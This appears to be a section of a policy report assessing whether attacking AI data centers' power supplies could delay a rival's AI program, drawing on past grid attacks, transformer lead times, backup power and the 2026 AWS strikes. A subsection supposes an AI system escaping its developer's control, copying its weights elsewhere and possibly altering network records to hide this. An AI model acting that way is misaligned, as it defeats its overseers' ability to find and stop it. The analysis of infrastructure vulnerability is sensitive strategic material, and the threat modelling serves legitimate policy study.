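Regulators are now writing rules for data centers as well, but to protect the grid rather than to protect the sites from attack. In July 2026, FERC told NERC to address the risks that large computing sites pose to the grid, and in October NERC asked for permission to register the sites' owners and operators (Troutman Energy Report, 2026). These risks come from how the sites behave electrically, for example when thousands of megawatts of demand suddenly switch to backup power.

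### How far the lessons apply to AI data centers

Three cases are too few to show how often attacks on power supply cause large outages. Even if these were random draws from the same kind of event, two large outages in three attacks would give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 99% for the true rate.

The Metcalf and Moore County attacks are also a biased sample, because they became famous for doing a lot of damage or cutting off power to a lot of people. Robb reported almost 1,700 physical security incidents on the grid in 2022, up 10.5% from the year before, and most had no effect on the grid. Dividing the number of outages by 1,700 wouldn't give a meaningful success rate, though, since many of those incidents were vandalism or tampering by people who may not have been trying to cause a blackout. According to UNC Charlotte's page, the most serious attacks have happened too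 rarely for anyone to say how vulnerable substations are.

It is also unclear whether the attacks succeeded, because nobody knows what the Metcalf or Moore County attackers wanted. If the Metcalf attackers wanted a blackout, they failed, but if they wanted to damage equipment or frighten people, they succeeded. Only the Tacoma attackers' aim is known. They wanted to commit burglary, which has little in common with stopping a training run.

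Damaging the power supply would stop an AI project only if it cut off the data center's grid supply, the site's backup power was insufficient, and the developer could not continue the work elsewhere. The Metcalf attack severely damaged a major substation, but customers kept their power, so even severe damage may not meet the first condition. The Moore County attack showed that local damage can cut off supply for days, but the customers were mostly homes and businesses without large backup systems.

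Moore County's hospital is probably the closest comparison to a data center in any of the three cases. It was a large customer by local standards, and it kept running on its generators after losing grid power for more than three days. An AI data center may need hundreds of times as much electricity, so the hospital's experience doesn't prove that a data center could do the same. But it does show that not every customer counted in the outage figures had to stop working.

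The effect of an attack also depends on the grid around the data center. A site with several independent routes for its electricity might keep its power, as Silicon Valley did in 2013, while one with fewer routes might have to wait for repairs. A foreign government would often have trouble telling which kind of site it faced, and it could not assume that extensive, visible damage would greatly disrupt computing.

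Some of the evidence about harm to bystanders applies more readily to attacks on a data center's power supply. The attacks in Moore County and near Tacoma cut power to homes, whether or not the attackers had a more specific target. A state that attacked equipment shared by a data center and a town would also harm bystanders, and the data center would be more likely than the town's residents to have generators. The attack could therefore leave residents without power while the AI kept running.

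The investigations also matter for deterrence, because under MAIM an attack is supposed to warn a rival that it has gone too far. Wellinghoff and the FBI disagreed about whether Metcalf was terrorism, and after four years, local and federal investigators have not established who attacked Moore County or why. A government attacked by another state might do better, because it would have intelligence services and a shorter list of suspects. But it would have to decide within days how to respond, perhaps before it knew whether the attack had anything to do with AI.

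## How quickly can damaged power infrastructure be repaired?

Utilities usually restore electricity within hours or days of an attack by rerouting power, installing temporary equipment and using spares. They may wait years for new equipment to replace what they lost. Some shortages have lasted months or years, most recently in Ukraine, but they followed campaigns of many attacks.

### Restoration and replacement

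The damage from the Metcalf attack took 27 days to repair, but customers barely noticed because operators could bring power in by other routes. Utilities can also restore service with spare equipment. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023), a review of transformer reserves by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that most of the ten utilities interviewed kept spares, some in storage and others already connected and running as surplus. Some utilities can also move a transformer from a less important substation or bring in a mobile substation, as happened near Tacoma.

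An outage lasts only until the fastest workable remedy is in place. Suppose a utility can't reroute power, but could have a mobile substation running in four days, a spare transformer in six weeks and a new one in two years. The outage would last four days. It would last two years only if neither of the faster options were available.

Slow replacement still matters because, until the new transformer arrives, the utility has less in reserve, and a second failure that would normally be harmless could cause an outage. Temporary equipment may also carry less power than the equipment it replaces, in which case some customers would have to use less.

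### The wait for a new transformer

A utility that orders a large power transformer today should expect to wait roughly two to four years. GAO got its figures from utilities, and the IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) draws on an industry survey. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, and EE Power's *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* both cite averages from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The newest estimate is from a Johns Hopkins University study by Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao, described in Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026).

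| Estimate | Earlier wait | Recent wait |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, one large US utility | 12 to 18 months | 18 to 36 months (2023) |
| NIAC, United States | Months (2020) | 2 to 4 years (2024) |
| Wood Mackenzie, average | About 50 weeks (2021) | 120 weeks (2024), 128 weeks (mid-2025) |
| IEA, worldwide | Average a little over half as long (2021) | Up to 4 years (2025) |
| Johns Hopkins, United States | About 6 months (2022) | More than 2 years (2026) |

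Estimates of how much the delays have grown differ, probably because they cover different sizes of transformer in different countries. The increase is fourfold in four years by the Johns Hopkins figures, about 2.5-fold by Wood Mackenzie's, and slightly less than twofold by the IEA's. In all three, a wait of a few months is no longer normal.

The delays could get worse. If electricity demand grows quickly, Dvorkin and Yao expect the United States to be almost 15% short of transformers by 2030, or about 25% short if a trade disruption cuts off materials. If demand grows modestly, they expect supply to be adequate. Data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the expected shortage of grid equipment, so the growth of AI is making the grid slower to repair.

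However, these waits apply to ordinary orders, and an AI developer might get its equipment sooner. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to deliver first to whoever pays the most. He told Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, that utilities already have to outbid data center developers who can pay extra for speed. A government that considered the developer's project vital could also order manufacturers to prioritize it.

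Cost would be a small obstacle for a leading AI project. Utilities told GAO that a large power transformer can cost as much as $10 million. Some utilities can't afford a spare at that price, but leading AI projects spend billions of dollars on hardware, and $10 million is only 1% of a billion. If an attack damaged equipment that served both an AI site and a small town, the town's utility could wait longer for a replacement than the AI project.

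### Spares and reserves

American utilities also share spare equipment with each other. GAO describes four voluntary schemes, with membership figures from late 2022 and early 2023.

| Scheme | How it works | When it applies | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) | Members must keep a set number of transformers and share them | After an act of terrorism and a presidential declaration of emergency | 57 owners of grid equipment |
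| SpareConnect | An online network connects utilities that need equipment with those that have it | Emergencies and other unusual failures | 120 owners of grid equipment |
| RESTORE | Members identify equipment they could share | Disasters and physical attacks | 40 utilities |
| Grid Assurance | Subscribers pay for a common stock of equipment, with transport planned in advance | Severe events, including physical attacks | 31 companies |

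Most members of these schemes are large utilities. None of the cooperatives or municipal utilities that GAO spoke to took part, some because of the cost and paperwork and others because they hadn't heard of the schemes. Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America's Power Grid*, an op-ed that calls for a larger reserve, adds that commercial and industrial customers are mostly left out too. Data centers are such customers, although the utilities that serve them may be members.

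The US Department of Energy (DOE) rejected a federally owned stockpile of large transformers in 2017. Canary Media's *For grid resiliency, Midwest utility joins others in sharing critical transmission equipment* quotes the department's conclusion that it would be better to build on the industry's own schemes. Because large transformers are usually custom-built, a spare for one substation may not fit another, and a national reserve would need many different types. Utilities and manufacturers also warned GAO that government purchases could lengthen the wait for other buyers. If several utilities lost equipment at once, someone would have to decide which ones got the spares.

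Other proposals are more modest. Some small utilities told GAO they would like a federal stock of mobile substations to use while they wait for permanent equipment. Utility Dive describes a "virtual reserve", in which the government would give manufacturers more certainty about future demand and could sell transformers during shortages.

Official concern about grid equipment has grown faster than the reserves of it. DOE cites an April 2026 presidential determination that grid equipment supply chains are essential to national defense. A month later, the department was still working on common transformer designs and had not produced the two plans GAO requested in 2023, one to fix the supply chain and one to help small utilities share equipment.

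### Germany in 2026

Attacks in Germany in 2026 caused one outage of several days and several disruptions that customers hardly noticed. On January 3, arsonists set fire to power cables in southwest Berlin, and a radical-left group claimed responsibility (Wehrmann, *Utilities call for tighter grid security after fresh attacks*, 2026). *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (The Insider, 2026) reports that 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses lost electricity and that district heating was disrupted. The last customers got their power back on the afternoon of January 7, after waiting about as long as most customers in Moore County.

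On September 1, two attacks on the grid affected much more generating capacity. In the morning, short circuits near a substation in Brandenburg, in eastern Germany, temporarily shut down one unit of a coal-fired power plant. That evening, an attack on a substation near Cologne took offline five coal-fired units with a combined capacity of 4,200 MW. According to ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026), neither attack caused a general outage, and the plants' owner expected the five units to be working again by the weekend.

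Germany lost generation equal to about four times the capacity of the world's largest AI data center in one evening, and other power plants and lines made up the difference. After a smaller loss in Berlin, customers went without power for days because the local cables that supplied them were damaged.

Police in Saxony, also in the east, then found 21 explosive devices near power lines before they could cause damage. On September 8, police detained a 48-year-old suspect near another coal-fired plant. Letters claiming responsibility for the attacks described them as a protest against fossil fuels, but investigators had not yet established whether all the incidents were connected. A week earlier, Brandenburg's interior minister had said he couldn't rule out the involvement of a foreign power. This suspicion was reasonable because the German government had just blamed Russia for an attempted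 drone attack on an airport.

Martin Braun, who directs a German research institute for energy systems, told The Insider that deliberate attacks could plausibly cause long regional outages but that a nationwide blackout would be much harder to cause. He said the length of an outage depends heavily on how quickly people can restore the damaged infrastructure, which in turn depends on spare equipment, repair logistics, secure communications and regular practice. A country can improve all of these before an attack.

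### Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999

The American-led air campaign against Iraq in 1991 lasted 43 days and damaged most of the country's main power plants. A Harvard team that studied public health in Iraq that spring found that electricity generation had fallen to about 4% of its prewar level by the end of the war. By early May, about two months after the ceasefire, it had recovered to a little over a fifth. Iraqi engineers restored more in the following years, partly by taking parts from wrecked plants to repair others. But sanctions restricted imports of equipment, and Iraq still couldn't meet demand when the United States invaded in 2003.

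Yugoslavia recovered much faster from its first large blackout. On the night of May 2, 1999, NATO strikes cut off electricity to about 70% of Serbia, and engineers restored most of the supply within about a day. NATO attacked the power system again later that month and did more lasting damage. The bombing ended in June, but Serbia still had power shortages the following winter.

The size of a blackout is a poor guide to its length. Iraq and Serbia both lost most of their electricity at some point, but Serbia's first blackout was short because the attack did little lasting damage. Iraq had to rebuild power plants with few imports, after six weeks in which any repair could have drawn another strike.

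### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine has repaired its power system repeatedly since Russia began large-scale attacks on it in October 2022. On November 23 of that year, strikes blacked out much of the country and disconnected its nuclear plants from the grid, but operators reconnected the plants within a day or two. By April 2023, after a winter of attacks, Ukraine had recovered enough to export electricity again. Russia then resumed large-scale attacks, and by mid-2024 Ukraine had lost more than half its prewar generating capacity to destruction, damage and occupation.

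The attacks became more frequent in autumn 2026. *Russia launches 128 attacks on Ukraine's energy grid in a single week* (Myrnyi, 2026) describes repair crews stopping for air raids and returning to work after each all-clear. Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the sector between September and late November, according to *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (ABC News, 2026). Even then, individual blackouts typically lasted hours. Repairs took four days around Kyiv, where more than 203,000 families had lost power, according to *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026). Almost 700,000 families were without power nationwide.

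Repeated attacks can cause a long power shortage even if each repair is quick. If attacks damage facilities at a steady rate, the average number out of service is that rate multiplied by the average repair time. Mukhina reports that strikes damaged ten facilities of the company DTEK around Kyiv in one week. If that rate continued and each repair took four days, about six facilities would be out of service on average (10/7 × 4 ≈ 5.7).

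This calculation assumes that repairs don't slow down, but in Ukraine they probably do. Mukhina's *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (2026) reports that repeat strikes were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it. In *Fix it, get hit again*, Vivdych (2026) reports that Ukraine's energy minister has also accused Russia of striking the repair crews. Each repair also uses up spare parts, which are slow to replace.

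Foreign donors provide much of the replacement equipment. One of the main channels is the Ukraine Energy Support Fund. The Energy Community, an organization that links the European Union's energy market with those of its neighbors, manages the fund. Donors had contributed €1,613.6 million by the end of 2025, but the fund had delivered only about €600 million of support by then, nearly three-quarters of it (€446.9 million) in 2025. Contributions have since passed €2.1 billion. Power generation equipment and transformers made up 40% of deliveries.

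A small delivery of equipment can sometimes restore power to many people. The Energy Community describes a case in which equipment worth €291,800 allowed crews to repair three substations, restoring power to 13 settlements and another 22,000 households in a nearby city. That is at most about €13 per household. The example comes from an appeal for donations and is presumably favorable, but it shows that restoring power can cost far less than rebuilding everything that was lost.

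The fund has also begun to build strategic reserves, according to the Energy Community (2026). In July it signed contracts for another €78.4 million of equipment, including transformers, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (*Ukraine Energy Support Fund receives EUR 180 million*, 2026).

These efforts were not enough to prevent a shortage. In June 2026 the head of DTEK expected the energy system to be better prepared for the coming winter than for the last one, according to *Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure Better Prepared for Winter, DTEK CEO Says* (Kyiv Post, 2026). By September, Ukraine had completed only 47% of its winter resilience plans, according to *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system* (Helme, 2026). In November Oleksandr Danylyuk, a military analyst at the think tank RUSI, told ABC News that the attacks were overwhelming the country's ability to repair the damage. Vivdych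 reports that the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions for December 4.

Ukraine still has a working grid after more than four years of attacks, although many people have electricity for only a few hours a day. The authorities ration power through scheduled cuts, partly to save it for essential facilities. A government that considered an AI project essential could give it the same priority as hospitals and waterworks. Even a long campaign against a region's grid might therefore leave the AI running while households lost power.

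### What a lasting halt would take

In these cases, single attacks caused outages of a few days at most, while the long shortages came from sustained bombing. A state that wanted to halt a rival's AI project for months by damaging its power supply would therefore probably have to keep attacking. If each repair took four days, as around Kyiv, keeping one site off the grid for six months would take about 45 attacks. Each attack would give the rival another occasion to retaliate, and the rival would probably add defenses and alternative supplies after the first few.

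A campaign that attacked a country's power system every four days would be a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* places physical attacks on AI projects below broader hostilities on its escalation ladder, but a government under such repeated attack would have little reason to see a difference. The attacker would also struggle to present the campaign as a warning, since a warning is supposed to give the other side time to respond before the next step.

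Iraq is an exception to this pattern because its power shortages lasted for years after the bombing stopped. An attacker may not have to keep attacking indefinitely if the damage is severe enough and the victim can't import equipment. But in Iraq this took a six-week war in which most of the country's power plants were attacked, and international sanctions that began months before the war and lasted until 2003. A state that is a serious competitor in AI would be much harder to isolate and would have more money and industry for repairs.

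Ukraine was exporting electricity by April 2023, after a winter of attacks had caused severe shortages. Even a sustained campaign may have only a temporary effect if the attacker pauses long enough for repairs to catch up.

A single attack could also cause a much longer outage than any described here if the utility had no other route, suitable spare or temporary equipment that could carry the load. This may be more likely than in the 1990s, because new transformers take longer to arrive and a utility that has used its last spare may go without one for years.

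Most of the evidence also concerns cities and regions, where utilities had many customers to reconnect and could start with the easiest. A data center is a single customer with very large demand, so its wait could be shorter or longer than average.

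## Would losing grid power stop the AI?

Losing grid power would stop the AI at some data centers within minutes, while others could keep running on their own generators for days. Ordinary cloud sites usually have enough backup power to keep operating. Many AI training sites have less, because their owners would rather lose a little work in a rare outage than pay for generators they hardly use. Even if the chips stop, the model and nearly all of the work remain intact. The developer can resume when the power returns, or sooner if it has enough chips at another site.

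### What happens when the grid supply fails

When grid power fails at an ordinary data center, batteries immediately take over and power the computers until the generators start. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for the electricity industry, gives typical battery run times of one to two minutes at the largest cloud sites, five minutes at other cloud and shared sites, and 10 to 15 minutes at sites that serve financial customers.

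Generators can run for much longer. Equinix, which rents out data center space, claims in *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026) that its generators start within seconds and can power an entire site for "days or even weeks". This is marketing, but *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026), a consultancy's analysis, also describes conventional cloud sites as having enough generators to run indefinitely. The outages in Moore County and Berlin lasted no more than about five days, so a data center with generators like these could probably have kept running through either one.

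If a site has batteries but no generators, the batteries can keep the machines running long enough to save a checkpoint of any model in training and shut down properly. Without batteries, the machines stop abruptly and the training run loses all progress since its last checkpoint. This is why *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) warns grid planners against assuming that AI training can stop at any moment without harm.

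*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of the same feature of training. Because a run can resume from a saved state, operators could slow or pause it when electricity is short. A developer that did this regularly would also get practice restarting runs, which would be useful after an attack.

### Backup power in Northern Virginia

The best public evidence that backup power works on a large scale comes from Northern Virginia, which has a high concentration of data centers. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center demand suddenly left the grid after a transmission line fault. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the data centers' own equipment had detected the disturbance and switched to backup power. The utility had not disconnected any customers. About 1,260 MW of the demand stayed off the grid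 for hours.

PJM, the regional grid operator, reports two later transfers, one of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and one of about 3,800 MW on July 22, 2026, the largest in its history. (Texas RE's figure of roughly 3,000 MW for the 2026 event seems to cover only the first of two drops in demand.) The 2026 transfer removed almost 4% of demand on PJM's system without a significant effect on reliability, according to PJM. PJM thinks the data centers are too sensitive and leave the grid too early.

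Data center owners have set up their facilities to switch from the grid to backup power at the first sign of a grid disturbance, and thousands of megawatts of computing can apparently do so at once. This is discouraging for a government considering an attack.

However, these events were much milder than a real loss of supply. The grid was still working, and the data centers could reconnect when their operators were ready. Running on backup power for a few hours also doesn't prove that a site could do so for several weeks. NERC and PJM were studying the effect on the grid, so their figures don't separate AI training from web hosting or show whether every server stayed on.

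### Why AI training sites may have less backup

An ordinary cloud site runs services that people are using, and even a short outage can break the operator's contracts. A training run has no users yet, so stopping it for an hour delays the finished model by an hour.

Meier and colleagues report that AI training centers typically don't use batteries for their computing equipment, because the work they would save in an outage isn't worth the cost. Loizeau reports that neoclouds, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, build data centers for about half the usual cost per megawatt, partly by providing backup power only for storage, networking and control systems. In countries with reliable grids, they often have no generators large enough to power the AI chips.

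Developers of large models also have to plan for interruptions. A single chip rarely fails, but a large training run uses so many that one soon will. *FFTrainer* (2025) estimates that in a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, chip failures alone have a 91% probability of causing a breakdown within three hours. Software that can recover from several breakdowns a day can also recover from a power cut, although restarting a whole site takes more work than replacing one machine.

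In *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, Lawrence (2026) argues that only a minority of builders will risk going without backup power at AI sites. He works for the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data center reliability, and says it knows of very large AI facilities with full protection. Full-size backup for a large campus often costs tens of millions of dollars, but the computing equipment costs so much more that leaving it idle is expensive too. Lawrence cites a cryptocurrency-mining company that lost more than $60 million of production in outages at data centers without redundant power.

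Developers could reasonably disagree about whether backup power is worth buying. As a rough calculation, suppose backup for a site costs $50 million, and the site's chips cost $5 billion and are obsolete after five years. Each idle day wastes about $2.7 million of the chips' value, so the backup pays for itself if it prevents about 18 days of downtime over the five years. A developer on a reliable grid would expect far less downtime than that, so backup wouldn't be worth buying unless outages would also lose it customers. A developer that expected another state to attack its power supply might expect enough downtime to justify the backup. If governments began to seriously threaten such attacks, AI sites would probably have more backup power by the time anyone carried them out.

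Loizeau and Lawrence are partly describing different companies, and neither counts the AI sites with and without full backup. The Uptime Institute also has a commercial interest in reliability. It seems safe to conclude that some large training sites would shut down soon after losing grid power and others would not, but the proportion is unclear.

Developers can depend less on one grid connection in two other ways. Some are building their own power plants. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would use on-site power as their main supply. Loizeau reports that developers also increasingly spread a single training run across several data centers, so that it can continue more slowly if one fails, but Lawrence calls this kind of protection "a non-starter" for training with current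 model designs.

### Training a model and running one

Finished models are harder to interrupt than training runs. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025) describes a January 2025 meeting of data center operators, where participants agreed that reliability matters more once a model is serving customers. Loizeau expects some of the cheaper AI sites to need more backup power if they start serving customers.

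Running finished AI models is also more spread out than training them, with hundreds of sites compared with a few dozen, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026). If a site running models lost power, the developer could send its requests to other sites with spare chips.

This is a problem for the deterrence proposals. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest AI doing AI research by itself as a redline. That research would certainly involve training new models, but much of it would consist of running existing ones, which could write code and plan experiments at any site with suitable chips. Cutting power to the main training site might therefore stop the training without stopping the research, though the researchers, human or AI, would have fewer chips for experiments, which could slow them down considerably.

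### What a shutdown leaves intact

A power cut normally does not damage the chips, the stored weights and checkpoints, or copies at other sites. The developer loses whatever existed only in the computers' working memory, including training progress since the last checkpoint.

The amount of progress lost depends on how recently the run saved a checkpoint. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, gives figures for a small run on 64 machines that saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, or about every 2.9 hours. In a simulation, one failure came 18 steps after a checkpoint and another came 2,366 steps after one. At about two seconds per step, repeating the lost steps would take 37 seconds after the first failure and 82 minutes after the second. Restarting from the checkpoint took another two and a half minutes each time. If failures come at random, the average loss is half the interval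 between checkpoints, or a little under an hour and a half for this run.

Larger training runs fail more often, so they have reason to save more often. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure. If saving takes time *s* and the average time between failures is *M*, a standard approximation for the best interval between saves is √(2*sM*). If saving takes one minute and failures come every three hours on average, this interval is about 19 minutes, and a failure loses less than 10 minutes of work on average. This fits Loizeau's view that an interruption may lose only seconds or minutes of computing.

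The operators at the 2025 meeting were more worried. O'Neil's notes include the warning that if an entire site goes down, the model "can be lost" and training may have to start again. This could happen if the only checkpoints were at that site and something destroyed the storage. Losing power alone shouldn't destroy the storage, and a developer can protect itself by keeping a recent checkpoint somewhere else.

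Restarting a large site takes longer than restarting a small run. *FFTrainer* cites a case in which just re-establishing communication among 2,048 chips took 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Staff would also have to bring the cooling and power systems back safely, which might take hours. But in an outage of several days or more, these delays add little to the loss from chips sitting idle while the power is out.

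### How much computing an outage would cost

Suppose a site with 10% of a developer's compute is offline for 30 days. The developer loses the equivalent of three days of its total capacity. It also loses the work the site had done since the last checkpoint. If that was three hours' work, the additional loss is equivalent to 18 minutes of the developer's total capacity.

In general, the loss is the site's share of the developer's compute multiplied by the length of the outage. This table gives the loss in days of the developer's total capacity, excluding work lost since the last checkpoint. Four days is about the length of the Moore County outage.

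| Site's share of the developer's compute | Dark for 4 days | Dark for 30 days | Dark for 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 3 | 18 |
| 25% | 1 | 7.5 | 45 |
| 50% | 2 | 15 | 90 |

Backup power reduces these figures in proportion to the share of chips it keeps running. If it kept 40% of the chips running at the site with a 10% share, the 30-day outage would remove 1.8 days of capacity instead of three.

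A 10% share may be too low for a developer's largest training site. If the whole industry trains its models at a few dozen sites, a single developer may have only a handful, and one of them could easily hold a quarter or more of its compute. Even a month-long outage there would take away only about a week's worth of the developer's total computing. For the loss to reach a month and a half's worth, the site would have to be without power for half a year, which would probably take repeated attacks.

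A 30-day outage could delay a particular project by anything from a few days to the full month. If the site that lost power was training the developer's most important model, and the developer waited for the power to return, the model would be 30 days late. If the developer instead copied the latest checkpoint to another site and postponed less urgent work there, the model might be only a few days late, although the developer would still have lost the same amount of capacity. This works only if the other site has enough suitable chips, and a very large run may not fit anywhere else. The delay to a national AI effort would also depend on the country's other developers.

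An attacker would find it hard to predict which of these would happen, because it would need to know what the site was training, where the checkpoints were stored, and how much spare computing capacity the developer had elsewhere. Developers can change all three quickly, especially if warned.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran's drone strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in March 2026 are the clearest case of a military attack on large commercial data centers. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), drones directly struck two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power inside its facilities, and water damage from firefighting.

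At one of the UAE sites, the fire department shut off both the main power and the generators for safety while it fought the fire. AWS then had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The site's own government could therefore cut both main and backup power by sending its firefighters.

About 60 AWS services went down in the region. Within days, AWS's main storage service began to improve for new data, but it still couldn't reliably retrieve data customers had already stored, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*.

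AWS at first expected to restore connections to the burning site's part of the network within several hours. By the next day, it expected recovery to take at least a day. It later warned that restoring normal operations would take several months and suspended the relevant billing for customers in both countries, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will 'take several months'*. In April, further disruption took the whole Bahrain region offline.

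On September 15, AWS announced that some of the losses were permanent. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company cannot recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE availability zones (separate groups of data centers within a region). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) adds that the company could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE.

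AWS had designed its regions to survive the loss of one zone, but in Bahrain the damage affected more than one. AWS reported that most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy (*AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, Haranas, 2026). Amazon had been urging customers to move their work elsewhere, and many did so before the losses became permanent.

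These strikes are not evidence of what an attack on a power supply would do, because fire, water and structural damage affected the buildings and the equipment inside. AWS was still replacing infrastructure six months later. If it had only lost electricity, it could have switched its computers back on when the supply returned, with the stored data still there.

The customers' recovery is more relevant to AI, because it shows how much copies elsewhere matter. Like AWS's better-prepared customers, an AI developer that kept copies of its weights at several sites would still have its model if it lost one site. Finding replacement chips would be harder. Most cloud customers need a small part of a data center, while a large training run may need all of one, and an Amazon business partner stressed to Haranas that AI computing capacity is scarce.

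### An AI system outside human control

If an AI system is outside its developer's control, cutting grid power to a data center will stop only the copies running there, and only if backup power is also off. The outcome depends mostly on whether a copy is running elsewhere, and much less on how long the outage lasts.

In the simplest case, the only running copy of the AI is at one data center, and a short outage could be enough because people would need only a few hours or days to take control of the machines. But the weights would still be in storage, so someone would have to secure them before the power returned. Otherwise the operator, or software that restarts automatically, could bring back the same system. Delaying a rival's project is much harder, because the developer wants to resume and the outage has to last as long as the attacker wants the work stopped.

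If a second copy is running elsewhere, the power cut removes only one copy and some of the system's computing capacity. That may still be worth doing, because a model running on a small number of stolen or rented chips can do less work at once than one with a whole data center, and it probably couldn't train a much larger successor. But the main problem would then be finding the second copy, and attacking the first site's power supply wouldn't help with that.

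Authorities may not know whether a copy of the weights exists elsewhere. Network records could show whether a file that large had left the building, but a system capable of evading its developer's control might also have altered the records. An abrupt power cut would make the investigation harder because it erases anything held only in working memory. An orderly shutdown would let investigators save some of this evidence first, but would keep the system running longer.

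## How much time could it buy?

Disabling the power supply of a rival's AI data centers would probably buy days or weeks, and months only if the attacks continued or repairs went unusually badly. Destroying the chips would buy more time but still only delay the rival. A quantitative model published in 2026 suggests that a government determined to continue would lose roughly one to five years if an attack destroyed much of its compute.

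### A model of destroyed compute

The model estimates how much later a country would reach a given level of AI if an attack destroyed some of its compute. It starts with a milestone, such as superintelligence, and the effective compute a developer would need to train a system that reaches it. Effective compute is physical compute adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given level of performance, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

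The author then forecasts how much compute the United States and China would have without an attack. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, because the author assumes it will become harder for China to import chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Another part of the model predicts how fast algorithms will improve. This also depends on compute, because researchers need chips to run experiments and increasingly use AI to design the experiments. Finally, the author removes some of the compute, runs the forecast again and calculates the delay as the difference between the two dates.

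The scenarios range from a single limited attack to a campaign that keeps destroying most new compute as it comes into service. Delays are longest in scenarios where the rival can't replace its losses at the normal rate. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario gives a delay of more than three years.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rule of thumb that a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of about one to two years. By this rough rule, a country that lost 90% of its chips would fall one to two years behind, which is near the bottom of the model's range. But the rule describes a lasting gap between two countries, so a country that could replace its chips quickly would lose less time.

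### Why the rival catches up

Most of the compute that a fast-growing AI program will use doesn't exist yet, so an attack can't destroy it. Suppose a country's compute triples every year and an attack destroys 90% of it, but new chips keep arriving as planned. The country would return to its pre-attack level in about seven months. A year after the attack, it would have 70% of the compute it had planned for that date, and it would reach that planned level about three months late.

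The rival can also make better use of the chips it has left. Several developers normally share a country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. After an attack, the government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading developer for research. The model assumes that the government could pool 90% of the surviving compute and of all new compute. Pooling nearly cancels the effect of a fairly large attack, and after a smaller one the leading developer can end up with more compute than before the attack.

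An attack could leave the leading developer with more compute than before if the government pools what survives for its use. Suppose the developer has 25% of the country's compute. If an attack destroys half of the total and the government gives the developer 90% of the rest, the developer ends up with 45% of the original total. The attack would have to destroy more than 72% of the total to leave the developer with less than it had before.

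Pooling would be disruptive because other companies would lose their chips and customers would lose services. But governments might do it even without an attack. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a think tank report on China's AI strategy, predicts that China will centralize its compute so that at least one of its developers can nearly match American ones. A country that had already done this would have less left to pool after an attack, so the model may overstate how much pooling would help it.

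Better algorithms can also make up for lost chips, possibly very quickly. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automated a company's AI research. At that rate, losing 90% of its chips would cancel out two months of progress. The actual setback would be longer, because the automated researchers would have lost most of their chips too. The guess is very uncertain, but it helps explain why an attack shortly before superintelligence might buy less time than an earlier one.

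*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion without a quantitative model. It argues that some sources of AI progress don't depend on large clusters of chips in particular places, so deterrence could delay the most advanced systems but is unlikely to stop progress permanently. It also argues that AI projects will probably adopt much stricter security, which would make later sabotage harder.

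### What this implies for power supply

The model assumes the chips are destroyed. Chips that only lose power can normally work again once it returns, so under the same assumptions, disabling the power supply should cause a shorter delay. This is an inference from the model, not one of its results.

A power outage could delay a country's AI program by at most about the length of the outage, plus the time needed to restart. If every AI data center in the country lost power for 30 days and had no backup, the program would resume a month later with the same chips, the same algorithms and almost the same checkpoints. In practice the delay would probably be shorter, because some sites would have backup power, researchers could do some of their work without the chips, and new chips would keep arriving. An attack that reached only some of the sites would cause even less delay, particularly if the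 government pooled the compute that still had power.

If the data center is destroyed, by contrast, the rival has to wait for new chips, so the delay can last much longer than the attack. If only the power supply is disabled, the owner can try to move the chips to another building with electricity. This would take time and might be impractical for a large site, since few buildings have that much spare power and cooling.

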